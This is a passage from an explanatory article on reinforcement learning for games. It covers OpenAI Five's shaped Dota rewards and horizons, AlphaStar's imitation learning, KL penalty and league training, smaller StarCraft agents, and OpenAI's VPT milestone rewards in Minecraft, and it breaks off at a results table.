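The designers adjusted these raw rewards in three ways before training used them.

OpenAI subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. The rewards of all ten heroes then add up to zero, so the two teams can't both gain reward by leaving each other alone and gathering gold. The subtraction also rewards defence without a separate entry in the table, because a team that saves its tower prevents the enemy from earning a reward that would be subtracted from its own.

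They also multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the number of minutes since the game began. Heroes grow so much stronger during a game that late play produces far more gold and kills than early play, and without the correction training would concentrate on the late game. The factor is 0.6 after 10 minutes, 0.36 after 20 and about 0.1 after 45. Destroying a barracks in minute 45 therefore earns about 0.6 instead of 6, while a win still earns 5, so in long games the reward is closer to the actual objective of winning.

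Finally, they shared rewards within the team. If a hero has earned ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

The "team spirit" parameter, τ, ranges from 0, where each hero receives only its own reward, to 1, where all five receive the team's average reward.

Take the kill worth 2.0 from above, and suppose it happens 20 minutes into the game. The victim receives −1 for dying, so the enemy average is −0.2 (leaving out changes in health). Subtracting this gives the killer 2.2 and each teammate 0.2. The time factor of 0.36 reduces these to 0.79 and 0.07, with an average of 0.216. Team spirit then divides the reward as follows:

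| Team spirit τ | Killer | Each teammate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The team earns 1.08 in every row, but τ changes how clearly the reward shows who earned it. With τ = 1, a hero who was buying items on the other side of the map gets as much reward as the killer, so the update makes buying items more likely too. With τ = 0, a hero has little reason to sacrifice itself for the team.

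The designers wanted to end at τ = 1 but started at 0.3. Their tests on early training support starting low. The run with τ = 0 learned fastest up to a level still far below good amateurs, and then the run with τ = 0.5 learned fastest. The designers expected τ = 1 to be best later in training, but these runs were too short to test this.

### Training in pieces of half a minute

OpenAI Five learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much one update can change the probability of an action. Five copies of the same network controlled the five heroes. The current version played itself in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%, so that it would not lose the ability to beat older strategies.

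A training game could take up to two hours. Early in the project, the system waited for each game to finish before learning from it, and by then the network had often been updated thousands of times. Learning from such old data was often useless or harmful. The final system sent data for training every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play.

Almost none of these pieces contains the end of a game. PPO evaluated an action mainly from the rewards and value estimates of the next 20 or so steps, less than three seconds of play. Anything later, including the win, could affect the update only through the value function, which had to learn to estimate what a position was worth many minutes before the result. The shaped rewards gave the value function nearer events to predict.

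### How much a distant win counts

Berner and colleagues describe the discount by its horizon, H = t/(1 − γ), where t is the 0.133 seconds of game time per step. A reward that lies one horizon away counts for about 37% of its full value. The reward for a win ten minutes away is then 5 × e^(−600/H), with H in seconds:

| Horizon | Used in | Value of a win ten minutes away |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | OpenAI Five, at the start | 0.0002 |
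| 180 seconds | Small experiments | 0.18 |
| 360 seconds | Rerun, at the end | 0.94 |
| 840 seconds | OpenAI Five, at the end | 2.4 |

Early in the game, a hero earns a reward of about 0.4 for a last hit, the killing blow on a small computer-controlled soldier called a creep. At a horizon of 180 seconds, a win ten minutes away is worth less than half as much as a last hit. At 840 seconds, it is worth six last hits. An agent with the shorter horizon mostly learns to collect the shaped rewards, and it learns to win only as far as collecting them leads to winning.

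To see whether a longer horizon helped, Berner and colleagues took an agent trained at a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training at several different horizons. Agents with longer horizons won more games against the original agent, up to the longest horizons tried, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains became smaller. The researchers concluded that their method could assign credit correctly over that length of time. This surprised many researchers, including those at OpenAI, who had believed that such long horizons would need fundamentally new algorithms. However, the test started from a skilled agent whose value function already worked well, so it doesn't show that an untrained agent could learn at the same horizon.

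The last extension of the horizon, to 840 seconds, also turned out to be unnecessary. After the project's final matches, OpenAI used the finished software to train a second agent, Rerun, from scratch. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computation that the original had used. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, although its horizon never went above 360 seconds and its team spirit stopped at 0.8.

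Combined with the reward for gold, a long horizon can also favor delaying a win. Suppose a team could finish the game at minute 20, and each of its heroes is out-earning the enemy average by 400 gold a minute. Playing for another minute earns each hero a reward of about 0.8. At a horizon of 840 seconds, the delay reduces the value of the rewards for the win and the ancient by only about 0.55, so waiting earns more. At 180 seconds, the reduction is about 2, so finishing earns more. These numbers are only illustrative, but a reward outside the theorem can change which policy is best in this way. In practice, OpenAI Five was not slow to finish, and it won one of its two games against the world champions in under 21 minutes.

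### Training on wins alone

Berner and colleagues also trained an agent only on whether it won or lost, with no shaped rewards. They compared it with a baseline agent that had the full reward table and a horizon of 180 seconds. At that horizon, a win 45 minutes away would have a weight of about 3 in 10 million, so they gave the win-only agent a horizon of one hour, which raises the weight to 0.47.

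OpenAI measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system in which random play scores 0. It estimated that a player rated 8.3 points above an opponent wins about 80% of games.

| Player | TrueSkill |
|---|---|
| Random play | 0 |
| Hand-written bot, which beats beginners but not amateurs | about 105 |
| Agent trained on wins alone | 155 |
| Version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions | 254 |

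The win-only agent consistently beat the hand-written bot, which surprised the designers. It needed much more play than the baseline to reach a given level. The designers watched its games and judged that it was weaker in the opening but had learned to coordinate fights toward the end. That pattern makes sense if credit assignment was the obstacle, because the final result is much better evidence about a fight in minute 40 than about a last hit in minute 3.

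This result fits the earlier argument that a contest gives a learning signal from the start of training. Creeps probably helped, since they march on the enemy base and attack its buildings on their own, so an ancient can fall even when the heroes play badly.

OpenAI had seen something similar in its earlier program for one-against-one Dota. With rewards for wins and losses only, that program learned about ten times more slowly and stalled for a while in the middle of training. It reached 70 on that project's TrueSkill scale, the level of semi-professionals, compared with 90 for the best version with shaped rewards. (The ratings for the two versions of the game are not comparable.)

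Creep blocking, which means walking in front of one's own creeps to slow them down, provided another test by accident. The designers had taught it to the one-against-one program with a special reward. Then a team member went on holiday and left a two-against-two agent training, and the agent learned creep blocking without that reward.

In the main text of the paper, Berner and colleagues call the extra signals "important for successful training" and refer the reader to the appendix that contains the win-only run. That run supports a narrower claim, that the signals greatly reduce the amount of play needed. For a project on this scale, that reduction could easily decide between success and failure. If the tenfold slowdown from one-against-one play carried over, Rerun's two months of training would become twenty.

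The experiment can't show whether an agent trained on wins alone would eventually have reached 254. It was a small run that ended long before the point where OpenAI Five could beat professionals. Rerun, with shaped rewards and far more computation, had already reached 210 after 13 days. The win-only curve might have flattened out at 170 or kept rising slowly past the champions' level. The two agents differed in their horizons as well as their rewards. The win-only agent's longer horizon makes returns noisier, which may explain some of its slower learning, although an agent rewarded only for winning could hardly do without a long horizon.

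### Scripts, random starts and a weakened Roshan

The win-only agent still relied on hand-written rules to buy items, choose which abilities to improve, decide which items a hero kept at hand and control the courier. OpenAI had written the plans for items and abilities for its scripted bot. Other rules removed actions that made no sense at the time, such as using a spell that had not yet recharged. The designers thought the agent could become stronger if it controlled everything itself, but it was superhuman before they made that change.

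An agent that was given control of a new action and used it badly at first might quickly learn never to use it, and so never discover the few situations where it helps. When the designers gave the network control of buyback, which lets a dead hero pay to return at once, they did so in a gradually growing share of games.

OpenAI also varied the training games by randomly changing the heroes' starting level, gold, speed and other properties. It had first used this method in 2017, when its one-against-one program was beating other bots but struggled against people. After the designers randomised the units, the program began to beat people too. They also varied the items heroes bought, partly using data on what people buy for each hero. According to Berner and colleagues, this was the only part of the system that relied on data from human games. OpenAI's statement that the agent used no human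 data is nearly right, although the scripts and the reward table contain a good deal of human knowledge.

Roshan, a powerful monster that stays in a fixed spot on the map, posed a problem much like the Minecraft tree. Killing it yields the Aegis, which earned every hero a reward of 5, but agents in early training always lost to it. By the time they were strong enough to win, they had learned to stay away. The designers set Roshan's health at random in each training game, anywhere from zero to full. In some games its health was so low that even a weak team could kill it, and the agent could then learn to fight it at higher health.

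One of these aids turned out to do little. The designers had noticed that their agents tended to move around in a group of five, so they assigned heroes to particular lanes, the paths between the two bases, and subtracted 0.15 from their reward for every second spent in the wrong one. When they later trained an agent without the assignments, it learned about as well, so the rule may not have been needed.

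### From losing to professionals to beating the champions

OpenAI Five played these matches against strong human teams:

| Date | Opponent | Wins–losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | 0–2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
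| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

OpenAI (2018) ranked the first opponents in the top 0.05% of players. The program lost only the third game against them, after the audience deliberately chose a bad set of heroes for it.

The two losses later that month came at The International, the game's world championship. Until shortly before the event, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, which kept bringing healing items and let the team attack without pause. The program had trained for only six days under the normal rule of one vulnerable courier per team. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) rejects the courier change as the reason for the losses, however, and calls for more training, bug fixes and less scripting.

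By the match against OG, the program had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota against itself, up from about 10,000 in August. It later won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, though some teams found ways to beat it.

OpenAI (2019) attributes the improvement since August to eight times as much training computation. The designers also doubled the size of the network's memory layer three days after the losses, increasing the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters. Over the following months, they gave it new observations and control of buyback. The reward table stayed almost the same, so the program went from losing to professionals to beating the world champions without better rewards for intermediate steps.

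## Imitating human replays, then training to win: AlphaStar

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to predict what people did in recorded games of StarCraft II, whereas OpenAI Five began with random play and had shaped rewards to guide it. DeepMind then trained AlphaStar on the results of games between agents, while still using the human games to guide it.

### Why trying things out fails in StarCraft II

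At each step, AlphaStar chooses what type of action to take, which units will carry it out, where to aim it, and how long to wait before observing the game again. That gives about 10²⁶ possible choices for each of the thousands of actions in a game.

In 2017 DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's developer, released software that lets programs play StarCraft II. The accompanying paper, *StarCraft II* (2017), reported that standard reinforcement learning agents could not learn to beat the easiest built-in opponent. One algorithm, A3C, won no games, according to *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018). These agents played against the built-in program rather than copies of themselves, so they had to learn against an opponent much stronger than they were.

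Self-play removes that problem but can leave an agent stuck with a strategy it already plays well. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals and colleagues describe a policy that has learned to build ground units and fight well with them. If it builds air units and uses them naively, it does worse. To do better, it would have to build air units and handle them well over thousands of steps, which random variation is very unlikely to produce.

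Suppose the policy wins half its games against a copy of itself with ground units, but only 10% when it tries air units. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the average returns are 0 and −0.8, so the update rule makes the policy less likely to build air units. A player who handled them well might win 70% of the same games, but the agent stops building them long before it learns how. The returns here push the policy away from the better strategy, whereas in the Minecraft tree task they are all equal and give it no direction.

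### Learning to predict human players

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the actions that people took in recorded play. DeepMind used 971,000 replays from players with a matchmaking rating (MMR) above 3,500, the top 22%. For each recorded action, the network receives the observations up to that moment and outputs probabilities for what the player did next. Training raises the probability of the action the player took. The loss is the negative natural log of that probability, which is 1.61 at 20% and 0.69 at 50%. AlphaGo's first network learned from human Go games in the same way.

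Imitation training uses no reward. The policy is trained to predict each action in a replay, so it can learn how to build and use air units without first winning a game with them. It also learns to copy the players' mistakes.

The network also receives a summary of the player's strategy, which Vinyals and colleagues call z. It lists the first 20 buildings and units the player made, along with the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that were present during the game. The researchers set z to zero 10% of the time so that the network also learned to play without a prescribed strategy.

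They then fine-tuned the policy on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. This raised its win rate against the built-in Elite bot from 87% to 96% in games where both sides played Protoss, one of the game's three races. Google DeepMind (2019) put that bot at around the level of a human player in the gold league, the third lowest of seven.

On Battle.net, Blizzard's online server, the agents trained only by imitation had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players. That rating is strong for agents that had never trained to win, but it is only slightly above the 3,500 a player needed to be included in the training data.

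### Training to win without forgetting the humans

In the second stage, agents play each other and receive a reward of −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. DeepMind did not discount this reward. The network starts with the cloned policy's parameters. It learns through a policy gradient method with a value function, as OpenAI Five did.

Good starting parameters can wear off, because every update changes them. DeepMind therefore added a KL penalty, a training cost that grows as the policy's action probabilities move away from those of the cloned policy. For cloned probabilities p and current probabilities π, the KL divergence is

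KL = Σ p(a) × log(p(a) / π(a))

where the sum runs over the actions a. It is zero when the two policies agree.

Suppose that in a single decision between ground and air units, the cloned policy chooses air 10% of the time. The divergence is 0 if the current policy also chooses air 10% of the time, 0.14 if it does so 1% of the time, and 0.60 at 0.01%. The penalty keeps growing as the probability approaches zero, so the policy can make air units rare but can't give them up without a large penalty.

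How rarely the agent chooses air depends on the weight of the penalty. With the earlier returns of 0 for ground and −0.8 for air, and an illustrative weight of 0.1, the effects of the reward and the penalty balance when the agent chooses air about 1% of the time. Over millions of games, that is still plenty of practice. The penalty also applies to every later step, so when the agent builds air units, it starts from the way human players use them. If it gets better with them, the difference in returns shrinks and the probability of choosing air rises again.

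Unlike potential-based shaping, a KL penalty can change which policy is best. If air units really were bad in that position, the agent would still build them about 1% of the time.

DeepMind also rewarded the main agents for following human strategies. At the start of a game, the program drew a z from the human data and gave it to the agent. One reward depended on the edit distance between the human's build order and the agent's, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other. If the human made a barracks, a refinery and a second base, and the agent skipped only the refinery, the distance was 1. Other rewards compared the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared in the two games. Each type of reward was active 25% of the time.

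An agent that draws a z with early flying units therefore earns some reward for making them even if it loses, which encourages it to practise strategies that currently lower its chance of winning. In other games it receives no z and chooses its own strategy. DeepMind used this unconditional mode for the matches against people.

AlphaStar still has to learn which of its actions led to a win or loss. During training, the value function sees the opponent's observations as well as the agent's own, which makes its estimates more accurate. Vinyals and colleagues found that this raised the average win rate against fixed opponents from 22% to 82%. The policy never sees the opponent's observations, and the finished agent plays without the value function.

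### What each use of human data contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested these aids by adding them one at a time. They measured Elo ratings in games against a fixed set of test agents and set a bot that never acts to 0:

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| Bot that never acts | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Built-in Very Easy bot | 418 |
| Built-in Elite bot | 603 |
| Imitation alone | 936 |
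| Reinforcement learning from the cloned parameters | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the build-order statistics z | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent remained well below the Very Easy bot, even though self-play against an equal copy gave it a learning signal from the first game.

Starting reinforcement learning from the cloned parameters also helped little on its own, adding only 84 points to the rating achieved by imitation. Adding the KL penalty brought another 380 points, and the build-order statistics brought 140 more. Most of the gain over imitation thus came from keeping the agent close to human behaviour throughout training. This is probably because the agent soon dropped many of the strategies it had copied when there was no penalty, though the ratings alone can't confirm this.

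These experiments covered one map, Kairos Junction, and one match-up, Protoss against Protoss. Each reinforcement learning run lasted 10¹⁰ steps, or a little over two days at the 50,000 steps a second that each AlphaStar agent processed, compared with 44 days for the full training. The agent without human data might have passed the Very Easy bot given more time. It also had no shaped rewards or simplified controls to make up for the missing data. The result therefore shows that this method needed human data at this scale, but not that StarCraft II can't be learned without it.

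The 140 points measure what the build-order statistics add to an agent already trained with the KL penalty. The statistics might have added more without the penalty, but DeepMind reports no run with that combination.

Another ablation suggests that exploration was the obstacle. AlphaStar could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, a limit meant to keep its speed comparable to a person's. Doubling the limit lowered its rating from 1,540 to 1,411, and removing it lowered the rating to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have spent more effort refining their control of units than learning diverse strategies.

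### Strategies that go in circles

StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a circle. An early attack may beat a player who spends everything on the economy, a solid defence may beat the early attack, and the economic player may outgrow the defender. An agent that trains only against its latest copy can cycle through such strategies indefinitely.

Fictitious self-play avoids this by choosing opponents uniformly from all past versions of the agent. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the resulting mixture of strategies converges to a Nash equilibrium. But as the agent improves, it wastes more and more games on old versions that it almost always beats.

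DeepMind's answer was prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), which chooses opponents according to how often the agent beats them. If the agent beats a past player with probability x, that player gets a weight of

f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ

where a larger p concentrates training more heavily on the hardest opponents. A player that the agent always beats has a weight of 0 and is never chosen. For agents that are struggling, DeepMind used x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of about equal strength. With three past players and p = 2, the shares of games would be:

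| Agent's win rate against the player | Uniform choice | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 55% |
| 20% | 33% | 72% | 35% |

Vinyals and colleagues compared the methods in the same small setting as before. They measured Elo, and they also measured forgetting as the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

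| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice of past versions | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced nearly the highest rating, but at any given time some past version usually beat the agent in more than half of their games. Combining self-play with prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) fixed this without making the agent weaker.

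### The league

Playing against its past versions can't prepare an agent for a strategy that none of them used, so DeepMind trained other agents to look for weaknesses. It called the collection of agents the league, and regularly added frozen copies of the agents in training as new players.

| Agent | Number | Trained to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents and every past player in the league |
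| Main exploiter | 3 | The current main agents |
| League exploiter | 6 | Every past player in the league |

The main agents, one for each race, later played against people. They spent 35% of their training games on self-play and 50% on prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) against all past players. The other 15% went to past main agents that they could no longer beat and to past main exploiters.

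A main exploiter only needs to beat the main agents, and a crude early attack is enough if it works. Once the exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the program adds a frozen copy of it to the league and resets the exploiter to the cloned policy. The main agents keep playing the frozen copy until they learn to beat it. An exploiter that wins less than 20% of its games against the current main agents can practise against their earlier versions first.

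League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. They have a 25% chance of resetting each time the program saves a copy. Their strategies can have weaknesses because the main exploiters don't target them.

Adding main exploiters to the small experiment raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The two types of exploiter added 284 points in total, compared with 520 for the KL penalty and the build-order statistics together.

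The full league trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. Among its Protoss players, Vinyals and colleagues looked for rock-paper-scissors cycles in which each player beat the next in at least 70% of games. They found about 3 million cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, which suggests that they improved steadily during training.

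### Ratings against people

DeepMind tested the agents anonymously on Battle.net, under limits on speed and camera view that a professional player had approved. The final agents played 30 games with each race:

| Race | MMR after imitation | MMR after full training | Final agent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 18 of 30 |

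AlphaStar started by imitating human players, and training to win then made it better than nearly all of them. All three final agents reached Grandmaster, the highest league, and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the European server.

Opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar and could not study it over a series of games. Vinyals and colleagues note that the ratings therefore don't directly measure how easily people could exploit it with practice. In December 2018, an earlier version had won all ten games against two professionals, Grzegorz Komincz and Dario Wünsch, but with looser limits on its speed and no restriction on its camera view. A prototype with a restricted camera view then lost to Komincz.

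Smithsonian Magazine quoted a more sceptical researcher, Churchill, who thought some people could still beat the final version of AlphaStar. He compared its victories to "beating benchwarmers in the NBA" and pointed out that it had to train on any new map, while human players adapt much faster.

### Agents with no replays

Even before AlphaStar, *TStarBots* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2018) described a StarCraft II agent, TStarBot1, that learned without human games. It started from scratch, played against the built-in bots and received only a reward of +1, 0 or −1 at the end of each game. It learned to beat the bots at all ten difficulty levels, including three at which they cheat. *TStarBots* cites forum estimates that put the top level at platinum to diamond rank, well below a professional.

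TStarBot1's designers replaced the game's controls with 165 ready-made actions. For example, the command to build a roach warren picks a random worker, finds a legal place and carries out the construction. Another hundred commands send the army from one zone of the map to another, with a fixed rule for retreating when a unit's health is low. The program also includes rules for which buildings each unit requires, and it blocks commands that are currently impossible. Sun and colleagues argue that people learn such rules in a moment from the game's text, while an agent needs an enormous amount of trial and error. TStarBot1 did not copy recorded games, but its controls contained a great deal of human knowledge. It also played only Zerg against Zerg on one map.

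In *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II*, Liu, Pang and colleagues took the ready-made actions from expert play instead of writing them by hand. This made the action space about ten times smaller, and a curriculum then helped the agent learn.

Developers have also trained agents for other strategy games without as many replays as AlphaStar had. Voss (2026) reports in *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* that an agent won 90% of its games against Warcraft III's hardest built-in opponent, which sees the whole map and collects double income. The developer gave the agent numbers describing the game instead of images, and kept adjusting the opponent's income so that the agent won about half its training games. This keeps the returns varied, much as playing an equally strong copy does in self-play.

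Generals.io is a simpler game of territory in which players also can't see the whole map. Its developer's first learning agent imitated people before it began self-play, as *Reinforcement learning · Generals.io* recounts. The later agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains by self-play on the final outcome and plays better than any human. As in Stratego, the agent didn't need human games despite the hidden information, even though players in Generals.io also move simultaneously.

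### Fewer replays, fewer computers

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) followed AlphaStar's method in *TStarBot-X* with far less data and computing power. They used 309,571 replays of Zerg-against-Zerg games. They first copied DeepMind's league as closely as they could, at about a thirtieth of its training speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks. They suspected that the agent was exploring too little, a problem the human data was supposed to solve.

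To fix this, they added more human knowledge. They fine-tuned separate starting agents on replays with particular units or strategies, so that the exploiters began with different styles, and wrote rules to teach the main agent basic facts about the game. After 57 days of training on a single map, and with no camera restriction, the main agent beat two Master players 11–0 and 13–0 and two Grandmasters 7–0 and 4–1.

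Wang, Song and colleagues (*SCC*, 2020) needed even fewer games. They trained cloned policies on 4,638, 15,579 and 105,034 replays, and all three peaked at a win rate slightly above 70% against the Elite bot. Game quality made more difference. A policy trained on 17,173 games with ratings above 5,300 won about 85% of the time. They trained their final cloned policy on the full set with larger batches, then on 3,458 wins by strong players, and it beat the Elite bot 97% of the time.

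SCC's reinforcement learning kept the KL penalty and the rewards for following human strategies, but restricted training to Terran against Terran on one map. In June 2020 the agent beat two professional champions, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each. A much smaller collection of human games than AlphaStar's was therefore enough to reach a professional level, at least in this narrower version of the game. Each SCC agent had also played less, the equivalent of 30 years of StarCraft against 200 for AlphaStar.

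SCC's exploiters started from a cloned policy but still had great difficulty discovering and executing a reaper rush, a common early attack, from wins and losses alone. Wang and colleagues trained an exploiter to do it by starting from the main agent and adding a reward for following the relevant human strategy. The main agent then learned to defend against the rush, including when human players tried it.

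On a still smaller scale, *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) used a single graphics card and about 18,000 games on one map. Reinforcement learning still improved the cloned policy significantly, though the agent was tested against built-in bots, not professionals.

### Language models at the controls

Recent StarCraft agents often use large language models, which may already have learned a good deal about the game from their training text. The usual interfaces remove much of the difficulty that AlphaStar faced. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) explains that TextStarCraft II drops detailed unit control and presents the game as a problem of high-level strategy. In *Orak* (2025), the model reads a written summary of the game and chooses five commands at a time from a list, and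 the game pauses until it answers. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) adds a network that predicts the next five seconds of the game, so the language model can revise a command before giving it.

Language models still play badly when the game doesn't pause for them. Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* had them play the original StarCraft in real time. The model that won all 18 of its games against the others issued about 13 actions a minute and still played no better than a beginner.

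Language models do better when they write a program to play for them. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), each model had one hour to write a bot for the original StarCraft, with code libraries and practice opponents but no internet access. The bots played only Protoss against Protoss on three maps. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote bots that won 7% of their games against three of the strongest human-written bots.

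## Pretraining on human video: VPT in Minecraft

AlphaStar could imitate people because StarCraft II replays record every action a player took. Minecraft had no comparable archive, only a vast supply of online videos. These show only the screen, and behavioural cloning also requires the player's key presses and mouse movements. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI filled in the missing actions with a method they called Video PreTraining, or VPT. They cloned a policy from the videos and then trained it with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe.

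### From screen recordings to keypresses

The researchers paid contractors $20 an hour to play Minecraft with software that recorded the screen and the controls. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that takes in 128 frames of video (6.4 seconds) at a time and outputs the action at each frame. On recordings held back from training, it predicted 90.6% of keypresses correctly and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement.

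Searches for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" turned up about 270,000 hours of video. Much of it had the player's face or a channel logo on the screen, or came from a mode in which players don't have to gather their own materials. A classifier trained on 8,800 hand-labelled images removed those segments and left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model then processed the videos in overlapping windows, labelling each frame with an action. The researchers kept only the labels from the middle half of each window, where the model had at least 32 frames of context on each side.

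Finally, they trained a policy with half a billion parameters, which they call the foundation model, to predict these labels from the current and earlier frames alone. Training took about nine days on 720 graphics processors. People do nothing in about 35% of frames, but early versions of the policy often did nothing in more than 95%, so the researchers removed idle frames from the training data.

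### Why a past action is easier to infer than the next one

Suppose half of all players who reach a certain tree hit it, and the other half turn left. A policy given only the frames so far can't predict the choice correctly more than 50% of the time, however much data it trains on. The inverse dynamics model is also given the frames that follow. If the trunk starts to crack in them, the player attacked, and if the view slides to the right, the player turned left.

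*On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (Morin, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) attributes the advantage to the rule that links two frames to an action, which is usually less random than a player's choices, as in the tree example, and also simpler. Pressing a key has much the same effect whoever presses it, while the decision to press it may depend on a plan the player made minutes ago.

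They also prove a bound on how much harm imperfect labels can do. Let h\* be the true probabilities of each action given the frames before and after it, and ĥ the inverse dynamics model's estimate. Let π\* be the human policy and π the policy cloned from the estimated labels. With unlimited video and a large enough network,

average KL(π\*, π) ≤ average KL(h\*, ĥ)

The cloned policy is then at least as close to the human policy as the labelling model is to the truth. This holds only on average over ordinary play, so large errors are still possible in rare situations. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) similarly warns that errors in inferred labels build up at the edges of the data.

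In Minecraft, Baker and colleagues found the inverse dynamics model about a hundred times more data-efficient than a policy cloned from the same recordings. To test how many recordings it needed, they trained several inverse dynamics models on different amounts of play and cloned a policy from each one's labels. The cloned policies crafted nothing unless the inverse dynamics model was trained on at least 10 hours of recordings, and they made crafting tables only when it was trained on at least 50 hours. There was little or no further gain beyond 100 hours of recordings, which cost about $2,000.

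### What imitation alone achieved

The foundation model learned to chop down trees without receiving any reward, which random play would almost never achieve. It occasionally turned the logs into planks and the planks into a crafting table, averaging 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, or about one every five hours, compared with 5.44 per hour for the contractors. It did not make wooden tools. It also swam, hunted animals, took items from village chests, and climbed by jumping and placing blocks under itself.

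Even this required the large video collection. In a comparison that used mostly smaller networks, policies cloned from up to 1,000 hours of contractor play made no crafting tables. Policies began to make them only when trained on more than 5,000 hours of data, which meant using the web videos.

Baker and colleagues then fine-tuned the foundation model on two narrower datasets. The first contained about 3,000 hours from the opening minutes of videos with descriptions such as "new world". The resulting early-game model made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and 6.1 times as many planks, but it showed no new skills. The second contained about 420 hours of contractors building a basic house from scratch. Fine-tuning on it multiplied the number of crafting tables by 213, and the model began to make wooden and then stone tools. (Applied to the earlier average of 0.19, that would be about 40 tables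 an hour, far more than any player needs.)

### Rewards on the way to a diamond pickaxe

For the reinforcement learning stage, the researchers gave the agent ten minutes, or 12,000 actions, to make a diamond pickaxe in a new world. Proficient players usually need more than twice as long. If the agent died, it dropped everything it was carrying, reappeared near its starting point, and continued with the time it had left.

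A reward for the pickaxe alone would have been hopelessly sparse, so they rewarded each item on a milestone list:

| Item | Number rewarded | Reward for each | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 | 1 |
| Stick | 16 | 1/16 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1/11 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
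| Coal | 5 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Torch | 16 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron ingot | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Diamond | No limit | 8/3 | No limit |
| Diamond pickaxe | No limit | 8 | No limit |

The VPT researchers wrote the reward list by working backwards from the diamond pickaxe and adding what each item requires. They also included coal and torches, which aren't required but which they expected to be useful. The quantity caps keep the agent from spending all ten minutes collecting rewards for wood. OpenAI Five's reward for gold had no such cap. Everything up to the iron pickaxe is worth 24 in total.

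The list of rewards can still encourage behavior that makes later items harder to get. Once the agent has a wooden pickaxe, it can earn the cobblestone reward fastest by digging straight down. But that leaves the crafting table on the surface, and the agent needs the table to make a stone pickaxe.

The discount factor of 0.999 per action made the intermediate rewards even more important. A reward 50 seconds away counted for 37% of its value. People often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe, and at that distance a diamond's reward of 8/3 shrinks to about 0.0001. The diamond reward therefore had little effect on what the agent learned to do more than a minute or two before finding one. The agent had to learn most of its searching from nearer rewards or from people.

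To preserve those habits, Baker and colleagues added a KL penalty like AlphaStar's, which penalized the agent for diverging from a frozen copy of the policy it started from. This replaced the entropy bonus, a common exploration aid that rewards an agent for varying its actions. When an agent has no information about where the next reward is, an entropy bonus pushes it toward uniformly random keypresses, while the KL penalty favors what a person might do. Because a heavy penalty kept the agent from learning to earn rewards and a light one failed to protect its skills, the researchers started the weight at 0.2 and reduced it by 0.05% after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, to about 0.03.

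### Four training runs

The full run took six days and about 1.3 million episodes, which amounts to some 25 years of play. To find out what each part of the recipe contributed, Baker and colleagues compared four conditions:

| Starting policy | KL penalty | Average reward | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
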